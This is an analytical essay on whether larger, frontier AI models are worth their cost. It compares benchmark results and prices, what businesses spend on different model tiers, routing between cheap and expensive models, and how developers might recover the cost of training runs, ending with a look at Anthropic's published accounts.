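| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.8% | 87.8% |
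| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% | 73.2% |

A lead in advanced mathematics evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of expert question. OpenAI's new flagship, Astra, beat Opus 5, a model from a lower tier, by 24 points on the Tier 4 mathematics problems. On the exam, however, Astra came last, behind Opus 5 and an older Fable. Among Anthropic's models, Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by about 15 points on Tier 4 but by less than two on the exam.

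The results don't explain why. OpenAI may have trained Astra more heavily on mathematics, Anthropic's models may use search better, or the exam may reward broad knowledge more than long reasoning. Scores on the exam still had room to rise, since Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% in November, according to Anthropic's own figures in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

### Recall of rare facts

Larger models could do better on expert questions because they can store more facts, apart from any advantage in finding ideas. A model that answers without looking anything up must have the relevant fact stored in its parameters, and N parameters of b bits each can hold at most N × b bits. For example, ten billion parameters at 16 bits each can hold at most 160 billion bits.

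A birthday within a known century takes about 15 bits to store, because it is one day among roughly 36,500. Birthdays alone would never fill such a model, but its parameters must also hold grammar, programming languages, reasoning methods and whatever else reduces the loss. The room left for facts is therefore much smaller than the limit.

How often a fact appears in the training text affects whether a model remembers it. Small models in Huang and colleagues' experiments forgot rare tasks that larger models remembered, and the same would plausibly happen with facts.

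If the k-th most common fact appears in proportion to k^(−1.4), as in Michaud and colleagues' frequency pattern, a model with room for ten times as many facts could store facts that are 10^1.4, or about 25, times rarer. Suppose the smaller model stores facts that appear at least 1,000 times in its training text. The larger one would then also store those that appear as few as about 40 times. Both models would store the common rate of sales tax in a large country, but only the larger one might store an exemption for one kind of farm equipment.

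A bigger training run can also help by covering more text. A fact that occurs once in every trillion tokens appears twice in a run on two trillion tokens and 20 times in a run on 20 trillion. A developer could also help a small model by repeating the fact in its training data, but would have to know in advance which facts users will need.

AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, measures what models know and how often they make things up. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy in November and GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Both cost $8 and $40, the highest price among that month's new models. We'd expect this result if the most expensive models are larger and larger models remember more, but nobody can plot accuracy against parameter count without knowing the models' sizes.

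Knowing the most facts doesn't guarantee the most reliable answers. The test's overall index, which runs from −100 to +100, also accounts for made-up answers. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led that index with 54 when it arrived in October. It also cost much less per task than Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's general index. To see how a cautious model can win, suppose that a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the rest scores 20, while one that gets 50 right and declines the rest scores 50. A developer can train a model to admit ignorance without making it larger.

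#### When search can do the remembering

A cheap model with a search tool can do without a large memory when the fact is written down somewhere, the question makes clear what to look for, and the model can recognise a reliable page. Many office questions meet these conditions. A clerk who needs the current postage rate to Norway is better off with a model that checks the carrier's price list, because even a perfect memory may be out of date. A firm's own refund policy was probably never in the training text, so someone has to supply the document to a model of any size.

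Search narrows the gap between tiers but doesn't close it. On BrowseComp, which tests difficult web research, Sol scored 90.4%, Terra 87.5% and Luna 83.3% in July. Luna failed about 17 questions in 100, and Sol about 10.

Search helps less when the user and the model don't know that something relevant exists. A mathematician may need a result from a distant field whose name appears nowhere in the problem. In the Erdős test, every model had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, yet four of the five solved nothing. They still had to work out which paper mattered and how to use it. A larger stored memory may help a model notice such connections, although the test can't separate that benefit from better reasoning. Memory also matters when a firm blocks internet access for security, unless it can provide a private library.

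### Price, size and tests that wear out

These comparisons would be more informative if price tracked model size, but there are several reasons to doubt that it does. TecAdmin lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at $1.50 and $4.50, although it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion at a time. Google planned to double the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon on 1 December without changing either model. Anthropic charged 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI made the same cut from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Prices reflect competition, chip supply and running costs as well as size, and they are an even weaker guide to training compute.

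thezvi notes that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's general index at its maximum effort setting, but ties with its closest rivals at 62 at the next setting down. Some of a flagship model's apparent advantage therefore comes from using more compute to answer each question.

Hard tests also become easy over time. In July the best score in OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 table was 7.8%, and by mid-November models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all above 97% on ARC Prize's list. Better harnesses helped in at least OpenAI's case. Sol and Luna were ten problems apart on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July, and by the end of September a model priced at $2 and $10 had solved the whole scored set. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy evaluations and uses a newer version of the exam, HLE-Diamond. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on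 that version, again behind Fable 5.2.

The Erdős set still had 51 unsolved problems at the end of October, so a larger model could still show a lead on it. But published solutions will enter the training text of later models, and Epoch AI plans to compare those models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended.

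## Do businesses pay for the largest models?

A business that wants the best model for its hardest problems must also decide whether to use it for everything else. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol. The cheapest models cost far less than either. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) compares GPT-5.5, at $5 and $30 in July, with an earlier lightweight model at $0.20 and $1.25. Roytburg's *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch. That brings it to $0.20 and $1.20, one twenty-fifth of Sol's launch price.

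OpenAI's results support using the cheaper tiers for routine work. In July, Luna came within about three points of Sol on business workflows and long professional projects, though it was far behind on advanced mathematics. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in September that she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. That would give OpenAI a strong incentive to use the cheapest model that could do each job, and customers would have little reason to care which one it used.

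### How much work needs a frontier model?

The Wharton business school and the consultancy Accenture published an estimate in their November 2026 report, *What Does Agentic AI Really Cost?* The report starts from more than 18,000 tasks and activities in O\*NET, the US catalogue of occupations that Mertens and colleagues also used, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton-Accenture Agentic Cost Framework (WAcX)* (2026).

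The researchers first removed tasks that involve too much physical activity or human contact for an AI agent, which left 11,339, according to Gerut (2026), in *Most work doesn’t need the Ferrari of AI*. They then scored each task on five kinds of complexity:

- the number of steps that depend on one another
- any laws, regulations or audits that the work must satisfy
- the number of computer systems involved
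- the sensitivity of the data
- the amount of data

More than 90% of the tasks were found to be routine enough for less expensive models. In each of 19 industries, only 6% to 11% of the work that agents could do was complex enough to typically need a frontier model.

These percentages come from a scoring scheme, not from a test of cheap and expensive models on the same tasks. Several criteria have little to do with what a larger model does better. Payroll data is sensitive whichever model handles it, and a firm may need tighter permissions and a human reviewer rather than a more capable model. A task that touches five systems may be hard for every model, and OpenAI's tiers scored almost the same on business workflows. On the other hand, the scheme ranks drafting copy as simple, although an advertiser might pay more for better copy.

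Accenture also has a commercial interest in the result. In July, Accenture (2026) announced a service that routes requests among different models and enforces AI budgets, which is easier to sell if cheaper models can handle most work. An earlier Accenture study, described in ITmedia's *「AIトークンコスト増を44％抑制」できる可能性も 高性能モデルの“使い過ぎ”、どう減らす？* (2026), estimated that about a tenth of 9,368 O\*NET tasks need a frontier model. The two results agree closely, but this adds little evidence because Accenture helped produce both from the same catalogue.

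The same study also surveyed 750 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue and found that 54% of AI requests went to a more powerful model than the task required. Accenture claims on a sales page that about 95% of business use runs on premium frontier models that the tasks don't need. That can't be true of the firms in the best available payment data, where frontier models produce only about half of all tokens.

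A small share of tasks can still account for most of a firm's spending. Suppose eight tasks in every hundred need a frontier model, each uses ten times as many tokens as an ordinary task, and each token costs four times as much. Those eight tasks cost 320 units and the other 92 tasks cost 92 units, so frontier models account for 78% of the bill. Some tasks also come up far more often than others. In capital markets, technology and aerospace, the Wharton and Accenture researchers found that the higher-volume tasks tended to be more complex. James Crowley, an Accenture co-author, said the report was not an argument against frontier models.

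### What Ramp's customers bought

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, has published the most detailed figures on what businesses buy. According to *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), Ramp's index covers card and bill payments by more than 70,000 US businesses. The figures for individual models come from a smaller group that uses Ramp's product for managing token spending. This group has a larger share of technology firms, so it probably overstates how much a typical business uses the newest models. Ramp also has a business interest, since firms worried about their AI bills are more likely to want such a product.

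Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that, a month after its release, Claude Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that the businesses it studied bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on its models. Sol therefore cost them no more per token than OpenAI's models did on average. Discounts for input that a model has already read may explain this, and they make list prices an unreliable guide to what businesses pay.

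One month of data can't establish the conclusion of Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, that Fable had reached the upper limit of what businesses would spend. Fable was a new class above Opus, which was already expensive, whereas Sol took over as OpenAI's standard flagship. Businesses still spent about three-quarters as much on Fable as on Sol, though Fable's price was roughly twice as high.

The data below for the next three months come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Ramp's October update and Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Ramp counts Opus, Fable, Sol and, in the latest figures, Astra as frontier models.

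| Month in 2026 | Share held by frontier models | Spending | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Peak of 53% of tokens, then 45% by early September | Almost no growth in token spending | $0.68 by early September, down from $1.15 in March |
| September | – | Almost no growth in token spending | Still falling |
| October | 69.5% of spending, up from 67.7% | Up 1.65% | Down 21% in a month |

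The 53% and 45% figures are frontier models' shares of tokens, not of spending. The share fell from a peak, and at 45% it was still higher than at the start of July. If 45% of tokens accounted for 67.7% of spending, a frontier token cost about 2.6 times as much as other tokens, on average. Businesses in Ramp's data put about two-thirds of their model spending into the most expensive models, even though most of their tokens come from cheaper ones.

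Some of Ramp's other figures are less solid. It reported that monthly spending per employee among the top 1% of firms fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. But Ramp had first put the July figure at about $7,400, and later raised it to $9,873 after adding more AI vendors. The revisions changed the July figure by a third, far more than the reported drop. Ramp warns that the group is small and its average is volatile.

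The two months of flat token spending are better evidence of a slowdown. Kharazian first suggested that engineers' summer holidays might be partly responsible, then rejected this because token volumes had gone up. In October, token prices fell 21% and overall AI spending rose 1.65%. If token spending rose at the same rate, businesses used about 29% more tokens for almost the same money.

In Ramp's data, about 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from firms, and most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee. In June, when that figure was $11.38, Ramp compared it to the price of one seat on a business subscription, where use isn't billed by the token. The shift between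 cheap and expensive models is therefore mostly a change in how programmers work, and it provides little evidence about bookkeepers or office managers.

### Traffic on OpenRouter and other evidence

OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, publishes how much they use each one. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied 100 trillion tokens from it. By late October 2026 the service was handling over 190 trillion tokens a week, according to the Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?*

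Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), based on data up to April, shows the same split as Ramp's figures. Premium models cost 10 to 30 times as much as cheaper ones and accounted for most of the spending but not most of the tokens. Codesota adds that the data can't distinguish efficient buyers from those who leave somebody else to deal with worse answers. For example, a company that sells a travel-booking assistant might halve its AI bill with a cheaper model while its customers spend longer correcting their bookings.

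Demand for more capable models also depends on the task. On OpenRouter, programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, while people often choose much weaker ones for role-play or translation. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most, since they chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. Tunguz, an investor, considers software architecture and security design the clearest cases where the best available model is worth its price.

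YipitData, which sells spending data to investors, disputes that businesses are turning away from the leading AI companies. Its panel of smaller firms' cloud spending shows those companies dominating despite talk of cost-cutting. But they sell cheaper models as well as expensive ones, so a firm that moves all its work from Anthropic's Opus to its cheaper Sonnet still counts as an Anthropic customer.

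SemiAnalysis argues that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. It reports that Fireworks, which runs such models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. Ramp found that only 3.6% of businesses used platforms like Fireworks in August. Both figures can be right, because a few heavy users can generate an enormous number of tokens.

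Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that the median firm on such a platform spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying firm. That month, 96.4% of the platforms' customers also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. These customers seem to use cheap models for additional work rather than to replace the expensive ones altogether.

### How routing works

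Firms can use several models, with software called a router deciding which one gets each request. The router can judge a request beforehand, using fixed rules or a small model, for example by sending a password query to a cheap model and a contract dispute to an expensive one. Or it can try the cheap model first and pass the task to the expensive one only if a check suggests that the answer is poor.

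The cost of trying the cheap model first is

expected cost = c + k + (1 − p)·C

where c is the cost of the cheap attempt, k is the cost of checking it, p is the share of answers that pass, and C is the cost of the expensive model. If the cheap attempt costs 10 cents, an automatic check costs 5 cents, 70% of answers pass and the expensive model costs $1, the average is 45 cents. But if an employee on $40 an hour spends a minute on each check, the average rises to about $1.07. The firm would then do better to send everything to the expensive model, unless somebody has to check that model's answers too.

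Accenture says routing has worked well for its own staff. One of its internal platforms handles about 8.7 trillion tokens a week, and Fortune (2026) reports that routing can cut the platform's costs to about a sixth of what frontier models alone would cost. Nobody outside the company has checked the cost figure or whether the cheaper answers were as good. Only 30% of the companies in Accenture's survey had introduced routing.

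LiteLLM, which makes routing software, has published more detailed tests. In its *Auto Routing Benchmark*, three models each answered the same 300 prompts, of which 120 were chat, 90 were reasoning questions with checkable answers and 90 were coding problems. One router scored each prompt's complexity by fixed rules, but the score did not predict when the cheap model would give an acceptable answer. The middle model cost 14.1 times as much as the cheap one and did worse, so moving up a tier would often have wasted money.

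The same problem may affect the Wharton and Accenture study, which also assigns work to models by scoring its complexity. It used different criteria and scored whole tasks instead of single prompts, so its scheme might work better. To find out, somebody would have to run a sample of the 11,339 tasks on both kinds of model.

A later LiteLLM test had a better result. The company reports that a router matched the quality of Claude Opus 5 on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 at 27% lower cost, including the cost of classifying each request. The router sent simple requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, medium ones to Sonnet 5 and the rest to Opus 5. Each task is worth nearly five percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest loss of quality. Up to four runs in each setup also hit faults in the test software or at the model provider.

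The savings from routing depend heavily on the type of work. In LiteLLM's simulation of 12,000 ordinary chat conversations, routing cost 64.9% less than using Opus 5 for everything, because only 10% of the requests went to Opus. For conversations full of code, 53% went to Opus and the saving fell to 20%. Engineering teams account for most of the spending in Ramp's data, so the businesses with the largest bills may save the smallest percentage.

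#### Costs that the price list leaves out

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) tested a different approach on a banking benchmark. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's typical failures and, in one version, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The saving in the title leaves out the cost of developers' time, and the method works only if somebody can tell successful runs from failed ones.

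Whether such a project is worthwhile can depend on the cost of developers' time. Suppose the work takes 80 hours at $100 an hour and cuts the AI bill by 93%. A firm that spends $100,000 a month on AI recovers the $8,000 in less than three days, but one that spends $1,000 a month needs almost nine months. Tunguz finds that the best score on Artificial Analysis's general index jumps about every three and a half months, so the smaller firm may want to change models and adapt its instructions again long before it recovers the money.

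The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as their price. McKinsey notes that agents can use up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a task as on another. About 60% of an agentic task's cost goes on refining answers, according to the McKinsey report summarised in EdexLive's *Managing token consumption and reasoning paths is the new essential skill*. A cheap model that needs several rounds of correction can therefore cost more than an expensive one that needs none. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sonnet 5.5 cost more than Opus 5.5 because it used more tokens.

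Switching models partway through a task adds to the cost. Kumari explains in *Tokens to usage* that the output the user sees may account for only 5% to 15% of an agent's tokens. The rest goes on reading context, such as documents and earlier steps. If a small model gets stuck after reading a 200-page contract, its replacement has to read the contract again. A firm can avoid some of this by assigning whole tasks to a model instead of individual steps, but then it has to recognise difficult tasks before work on them starts.

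### Have buyers had enough capability?

Chris Selland, writing for the Christensen Institute, argues that frontier models may be overshooting what customers need. The idea comes from Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, in which market leaders keep improving their products for the most demanding customers until the products are better and more expensive than ordinary customers require. Simpler, cheaper rivals then take over the ordinary work, and they improve too.

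Some of Ramp's evidence fits this account. Firms told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the company-wide default because these still performed very well. Kharazian told Roytburg that businesses were willing to pay high prices but compared products, and that the mid-tier ones were "also really good". Average prices jumped when Fable and Sol came out, then drifted back down.

The cheaper models gaining this work, however, come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. Buyers who choose a lower tier don't always get a less capable model, either. Ramp groups models by product name. It would count a programmer who switched from Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, as still using a frontier model, but would count one who moved from Opus 4.8 to the newer Sonnet 5.5 as leaving the frontier. Its figures therefore can't show whether buyers who move to a lower tier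 are accepting less capability or getting more.

High prices could also hide demand for better models. Suppose a firm can buy customer-service replies for 1 cent each from a small model or 10 cents each from a flagship that makes two fewer mistakes per 100 replies. If each mistake costs $3 to fix, the flagship saves $6 per 100 replies but costs $9 more, so the firm uses the small model. If the flagship's price falls to 5 cents, it costs only $4 more and the firm switches. The firm valued the improvement at both prices, but its purchases showed this only after the price fell.

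In Accenture's survey, 95% of executives said they would increase their total AI spending if token prices fell by 25% or more. In Ramp's data, though, a larger fall in prices mostly brought higher volumes and flat spending. Ramp's data doesn't isolate how buyers respond to price, because the average price also falls when they choose cheaper models. If a firm buys 100 million tokens at $2 per million and 100 million at 50 cents per million, its average price is $1.25 per million. Moving half of the expensive tokens to the cheaper model lowers that average by 30% without any change in list prices.

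Rationing has a similar effect, because it prevents employees from using an expensive model even where the model would pay for itself. Accenture has told its staff to stop using AI for unnecessary tasks, ITPro reports, and Roytburg mentions that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Cohen (2026) argues against capping AI use in *Our AI agent experience* because, he says, a firm can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. Cohen runs a company called AI Economics, and his article is an opinion piece, so it isn't evidence that the capped work was valuable.

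Many firms have no good way to tell whether a better model would be worth the money. Companies in Accenture's survey could connect less than a fifth of their token spending to a measurable financial result, and only 35% could calculate the cost per result even for their most important use of AI. A manager who doesn't know what the current model is worth can hardly judge what a slightly better one would add, so the cheaper model is easier to defend when the budget is tight.

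Eric Bradlow, a Wharton co-author of the November report, told Gerut that most companies probably use their most sophisticated model for a whole workflow because people want the newest thing. If he is right, some of the two-thirds of spending that goes to frontier models reflects habit or inattention, and companies could reduce it by routing simpler tasks to cheaper models. Ramp's token figures suggest that its customers already divide their work among models more than he thinks.

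Businesses may also need time to find work that requires more capable models. Kumari cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025, but that the share deploying agents was below 10% in nearly every business function. An employee who only asks a chatbot to reword emails has little use for a model that can work alone for hours. Merali's experiments suggested a related limit, since people who edited the models' drafts got little extra quality from better models.

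Customer support's share of the spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but that demand may not reach the most expensive models. Ramp expects support teams to choose fast, cheap models for their chatbots, though it hasn't published which ones they use. Automating a whole support desk doesn't make each refund query harder, so AI could spread through many more offices without most of the new work going to flagship models.

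## When is a larger training run still worth its cost?

A firm can work out what a better model is worth from how often each model fails, what a failure costs, and how much more the better model costs to run. A developer planning a larger training run has to add up that value across all its customers and guess how much it can charge before a competitor offers the same capability for less.

### The value of fewer failures

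Suppose a mishandled refund query costs a firm $20 to fix, and a better model raises the success rate from 96% to 98%. The better model prevents two failures in every hundred queries, so it is worth 0.02 × $20, or $0.40 a query. Now suppose a failed software project costs $4,000, and the better model raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. The better model is then worth 0.20 × $4,000, or $800 a project.

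One project is therefore worth as much as 2,000 queries. But a large retailer may answer 2,000 queries in a morning and start only a few such projects a year, so the volume of routine work alone can justify a better model.

The larger model's running cost matters far more for the queries than for the project. The firm gains 25 cents per query if the larger model costs 15 cents more to run, but loses 10 cents if it costs 50 cents more. On the project, the firm still gains $760 even if the larger model costs an extra $40.

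Checking answers also changes the result. Suppose an employee on $40 an hour can check an answer in 45 seconds, which costs 50 cents, and can fix any mistake for $5 before it reaches the customer. The table shows the average combined cost of mistakes and checking per query, excluding the cost of running the model.

| | Smaller model (96%) | Larger model (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0.80 | $0.40 |
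| Check every answer | $0.70 | $0.60 |

The firm should check the smaller model's answers and send out the larger model's unchecked. Switching to the larger model then saves 30 cents a query, or 15 cents after the extra running cost. The larger model pays for itself here only because the firm can stop checking. If a regulator requires a check either way, the switch saves 10 cents, which is less than the 15 cents of extra running cost.

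On the software project, the firm may be able to test the result and try again. Suppose each attempt costs $400 to test, plus $10 for the smaller model or $50 for the larger one. The smaller model needs 2.5 attempts on average and the larger one needs 1.67, so a finished project costs $1,025 with the smaller model and $750 with the larger one. The larger model then saves $275 a project instead of $760. But this assumes that each attempt is equally likely to succeed, even after earlier failures. If the smaller model makes the same mistake every time, retrying won't help, and the larger model may be worth much more.

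### How many tasks would pay for a run?

If a larger run cost a developer an extra $1 billion and brought the improvements above, the developer would need 2.5 billion queries or 1.25 million projects to recover the money. This ignores running costs and assumes the developer could charge for the whole benefit.

The next run costs ten times as much. If it halves the failure rate on queries again, from 2% to 1%, the improvement is worth 20 cents a query, and the developer needs 50 billion queries to recover the cost, 20 times as many as before. If it raises the success rate on projects from 60% to 75%, the improvement is worth $600 a project, and the developer needs about 17 million projects, 13 times as many as before.

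Developers can't charge for the whole benefit, because a customer who pays 40 cents extra to save 40 cents has no reason to switch. If the developer keeps half the benefit, it needs twice as many tasks to recover the cost of training. Cheap, reliable AI may create new demand, but a firm that already automates all its refund queries can't easily find 20 times as many.

### The supersonic aircraft

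Raffel compares language models with airliners, using a story from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. In the mid-1960s, after years of steady gains in speed, Boeing's main goal was to build a supersonic passenger aircraft, and the 747 was a secondary project. Some people expected commercial space travel to follow. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving the duration of a transatlantic flight wasn't worth the extra cost and noise.

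Raffel suspects that language models are approaching a similar point. He finds it hard to imagine dramatic benefits from better models in areas where current ones already work well, and asks whether someone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can solve Erdős problems. He suggests that developers put more effort into shrinking models that are good enough.

The comparison with supersonic aircraft fits running costs better than training costs. A supersonic aircraft burns extra fuel on every flight, whereas a developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all its users' queries. A $1 billion run adds 40 cents per query over 2.5 billion queries, but only 4 cents over 25 billion. The cost of running a model of a given ability also falls quickly.

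Passengers also have limited time to gain, since a faster aircraft can't save more than the length of the flight. The refund queries have a similar limit, because a better model can't prevent more than the remaining failures. The comparison fits less well for a software project that a current model can't finish at all. Buyers in Ramp's data still put about two-thirds of their model spending into frontier models, so many of them evidently think better models are worth the price. Some may be paying out of habit, but Raffel's argument is also an opinion and doesn't measure what better models are worth.

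### How long does a lead last?

A developer can charge a high price only while nobody else offers the same capability. Fogelson and colleagues note that open-weight models have often matched expensive closed models in less than a year. Raffel cites reports that, with the right software, open-weight models running on modest consumer hardware already approach the best closed models of late 2025 as coding assistants. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GLM-5.3 overtook GPT-5.6 Sol after seven weeks.

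The delay depends on the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro was close to Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Moonshot's own results but scored less than half as high on Program Bench. A developer may also keep its best methods and data secret. Fogelson and colleagues point out that this would slow followers, although they would still catch up on measures with a ceiling if some methods kept spreading.

Even when the leaders are only slightly ahead, small training runs may not be enough to follow them. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its developer followed the leaders partly by building a very large model. Followers can also learn from the leaders' outputs, so they might have less to copy if the leaders stopped scaling.

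#### The price of a fixed capability

Falling prices shorten the lead further. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of a given ability falls ninefold a year, so a task that costs $1 today would cost about 11 cents in a year. This was the slowest of several estimates they considered, and they chose it partly to limit the effect of price wars.

They use this to estimate how quickly someone who only rents models can catch up. When running costs fall ninefold, the same money can run a model that is effectively nine times larger. If developers increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, in line with the Chinchilla results, a model nine times larger takes 81 times the training compute. The training compute of the models a buyer can afford on a fixed budget therefore grows much faster than that of frontier models.

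Suppose the buyer can afford a model one-hundredth the size of the largest one. If the largest model's training compute grows fivefold a year, its size grows about 2.2-fold, so the gap between it and what the buyer can afford shrinks by a factor of four each year and closes in a little over three years. After that, the buyer can rent the best model available.

This probably makes catching up look too easy. The price per token can fall while the price per task rises, because newer models often reason for longer. Some price cuts also come from competition or thinner profits, and those cuts can't continue forever. The ninefold figure includes gains from distillation and other ways of making small models behave like larger ones, so the buyer couldn't necessarily run a model with nine times as many parameters.

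Anthropic's recent prices suggest that efficiency accounts for some of the decline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company reports that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less for typical work than Fable 5. It attributes both cuts to lower prices and better efficiency, and claims that they preserved its margins.

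Falling prices make it harder for a developer to recover the cost of an old run, but they can also create customers for large models. In the refund example, a ninefold fall would cut the larger model's extra cost per query from 50 cents to less than 6 cents, turning the firm's 10-cent loss into a 34-cent gain. The smaller model may also have improved by then, so the developer benefits only if the larger one still makes noticeably fewer mistakes.

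### Teachers and research assistants

A large model can pay for itself even if few customers use it directly, because the developer can use it to train smaller models by distillation. If a small model answers 100 billion queries, and distilling it from a better large model makes each answer worth one cent more, the better model has added $1 billion of value. Part of the large run's cost would then count as a cost of the small model, even though customers pay only the small model's price.

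Large models can be used to train small ones, as DistilBERT showed, but it is less clear that each larger teacher produces a better student. Huang and colleagues found that small models lost the ability to do rare tasks that larger ones retained, so a student may lack the capacity to learn what a larger teacher adds. Rivals can also train on a model's public answers and get some of the benefit without the cost of the larger run. Raffel's proposal to shrink good-enough models needs a teacher, but an existing model could fill that role.

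Large models may also speed up AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI systems do the research that improves the next AI systems. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

Even a modest improvement in a model could pay for a substantial training run through the developer's own use, without revenue from outside customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If a better model made that compute 10% more productive, the gain would be worth about $600 million every six months.

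But the prospectus describes Anthropic's plans and doesn't show that a larger model makes researchers 10% more productive. OpenAI's results for its July tiers are mixed, since the cheaper Terra scored higher than Sol on two tests of AI research. Research can also run into the limit that Whitfill and colleagues describe, where a model proposes more experiments than the company has compute to run. A larger training run leaves less compute for those experiments.

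### Work that only the best model can do

A more expensive model can be worth using even if it rarely succeeds, as long as cheaper models have no chance of success. Suppose an engineering firm would pay $50,000 for a proof that a design always meets a safety requirement, and no cheaper model can find one. An attempt with a 3% chance of success is worth $1,500 on average, so the firm could reasonably spend a few hundred dollars on it. GPT-6 Astra had about that success rate on the FrontierMath Erdős test, and its two solutions cost less than $250 each.

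Such work can support high prices, but perhaps not for long. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol overtook Astra within a month. Nobody has shown that enough customers have such problems to pay for a run costing billions, and mathematicians post many open questions without offering money for the answers.

Sometimes the best model earns all the profit, even if its lead is tiny. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to the highest-scoring model. If the profit is $100 million and the winner scores 90.1% against a rival's 90.0%, the extra tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 million.

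Luck and the buyer's preferences affect many contests, so Fogelson and colleagues suggest using expected win rates for them. A model with a 27-point Elo lead, like the one Sonnet 4.6 had over Opus 4.6 on office tasks, should win about 54% of the time. In a contest for a $100 million contract, that lead adds only $4 million in expected value over an even chance. A 180-point lead, like Fable 5's over Opus 4.8, adds $24 million.

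Many customers buy AI models from several developers, so the market doesn't look like a contest with one winner. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a poor reception for several Opus models and to strong competition from Astra. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in three months, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Falling behind seems to slow a developer's growth without driving customers away all at once.

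### Training costs and revenue at Anthropic

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). They show how much the company spends on compute, but not the cost of any one training run. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware, which took revenue, total compute and serving costs from the prospectus and estimated the research row itself.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
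|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Research row as a share of revenue | 103% | 36% |

Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold while its research compute rose about fivefold. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, or 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. That left almost $11 billion for research, salaries and everything else. On these figures, the business could support its research spending in early 2026, but not a year earlier.

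The final training runs were probably a small part of that spending. If they took about a tenth of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, they cost Anthropic roughly $600 million in six months, or less than 4% of revenue. Anthropic's actual share could be quite different. A single run could grow several times larger and still be affordable, as long as the experiments and data generation supporting it didn't grow at the same rate.

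These figures don't show that larger runs caused the revenue. Better methods, coding tools, sales staff and older models all contributed. Anthropic also buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand surged, revenue rose faster than compute costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue per dollar of compute passed $2 in the second quarter. Some of that improvement may disappear when the new capacity arrives.

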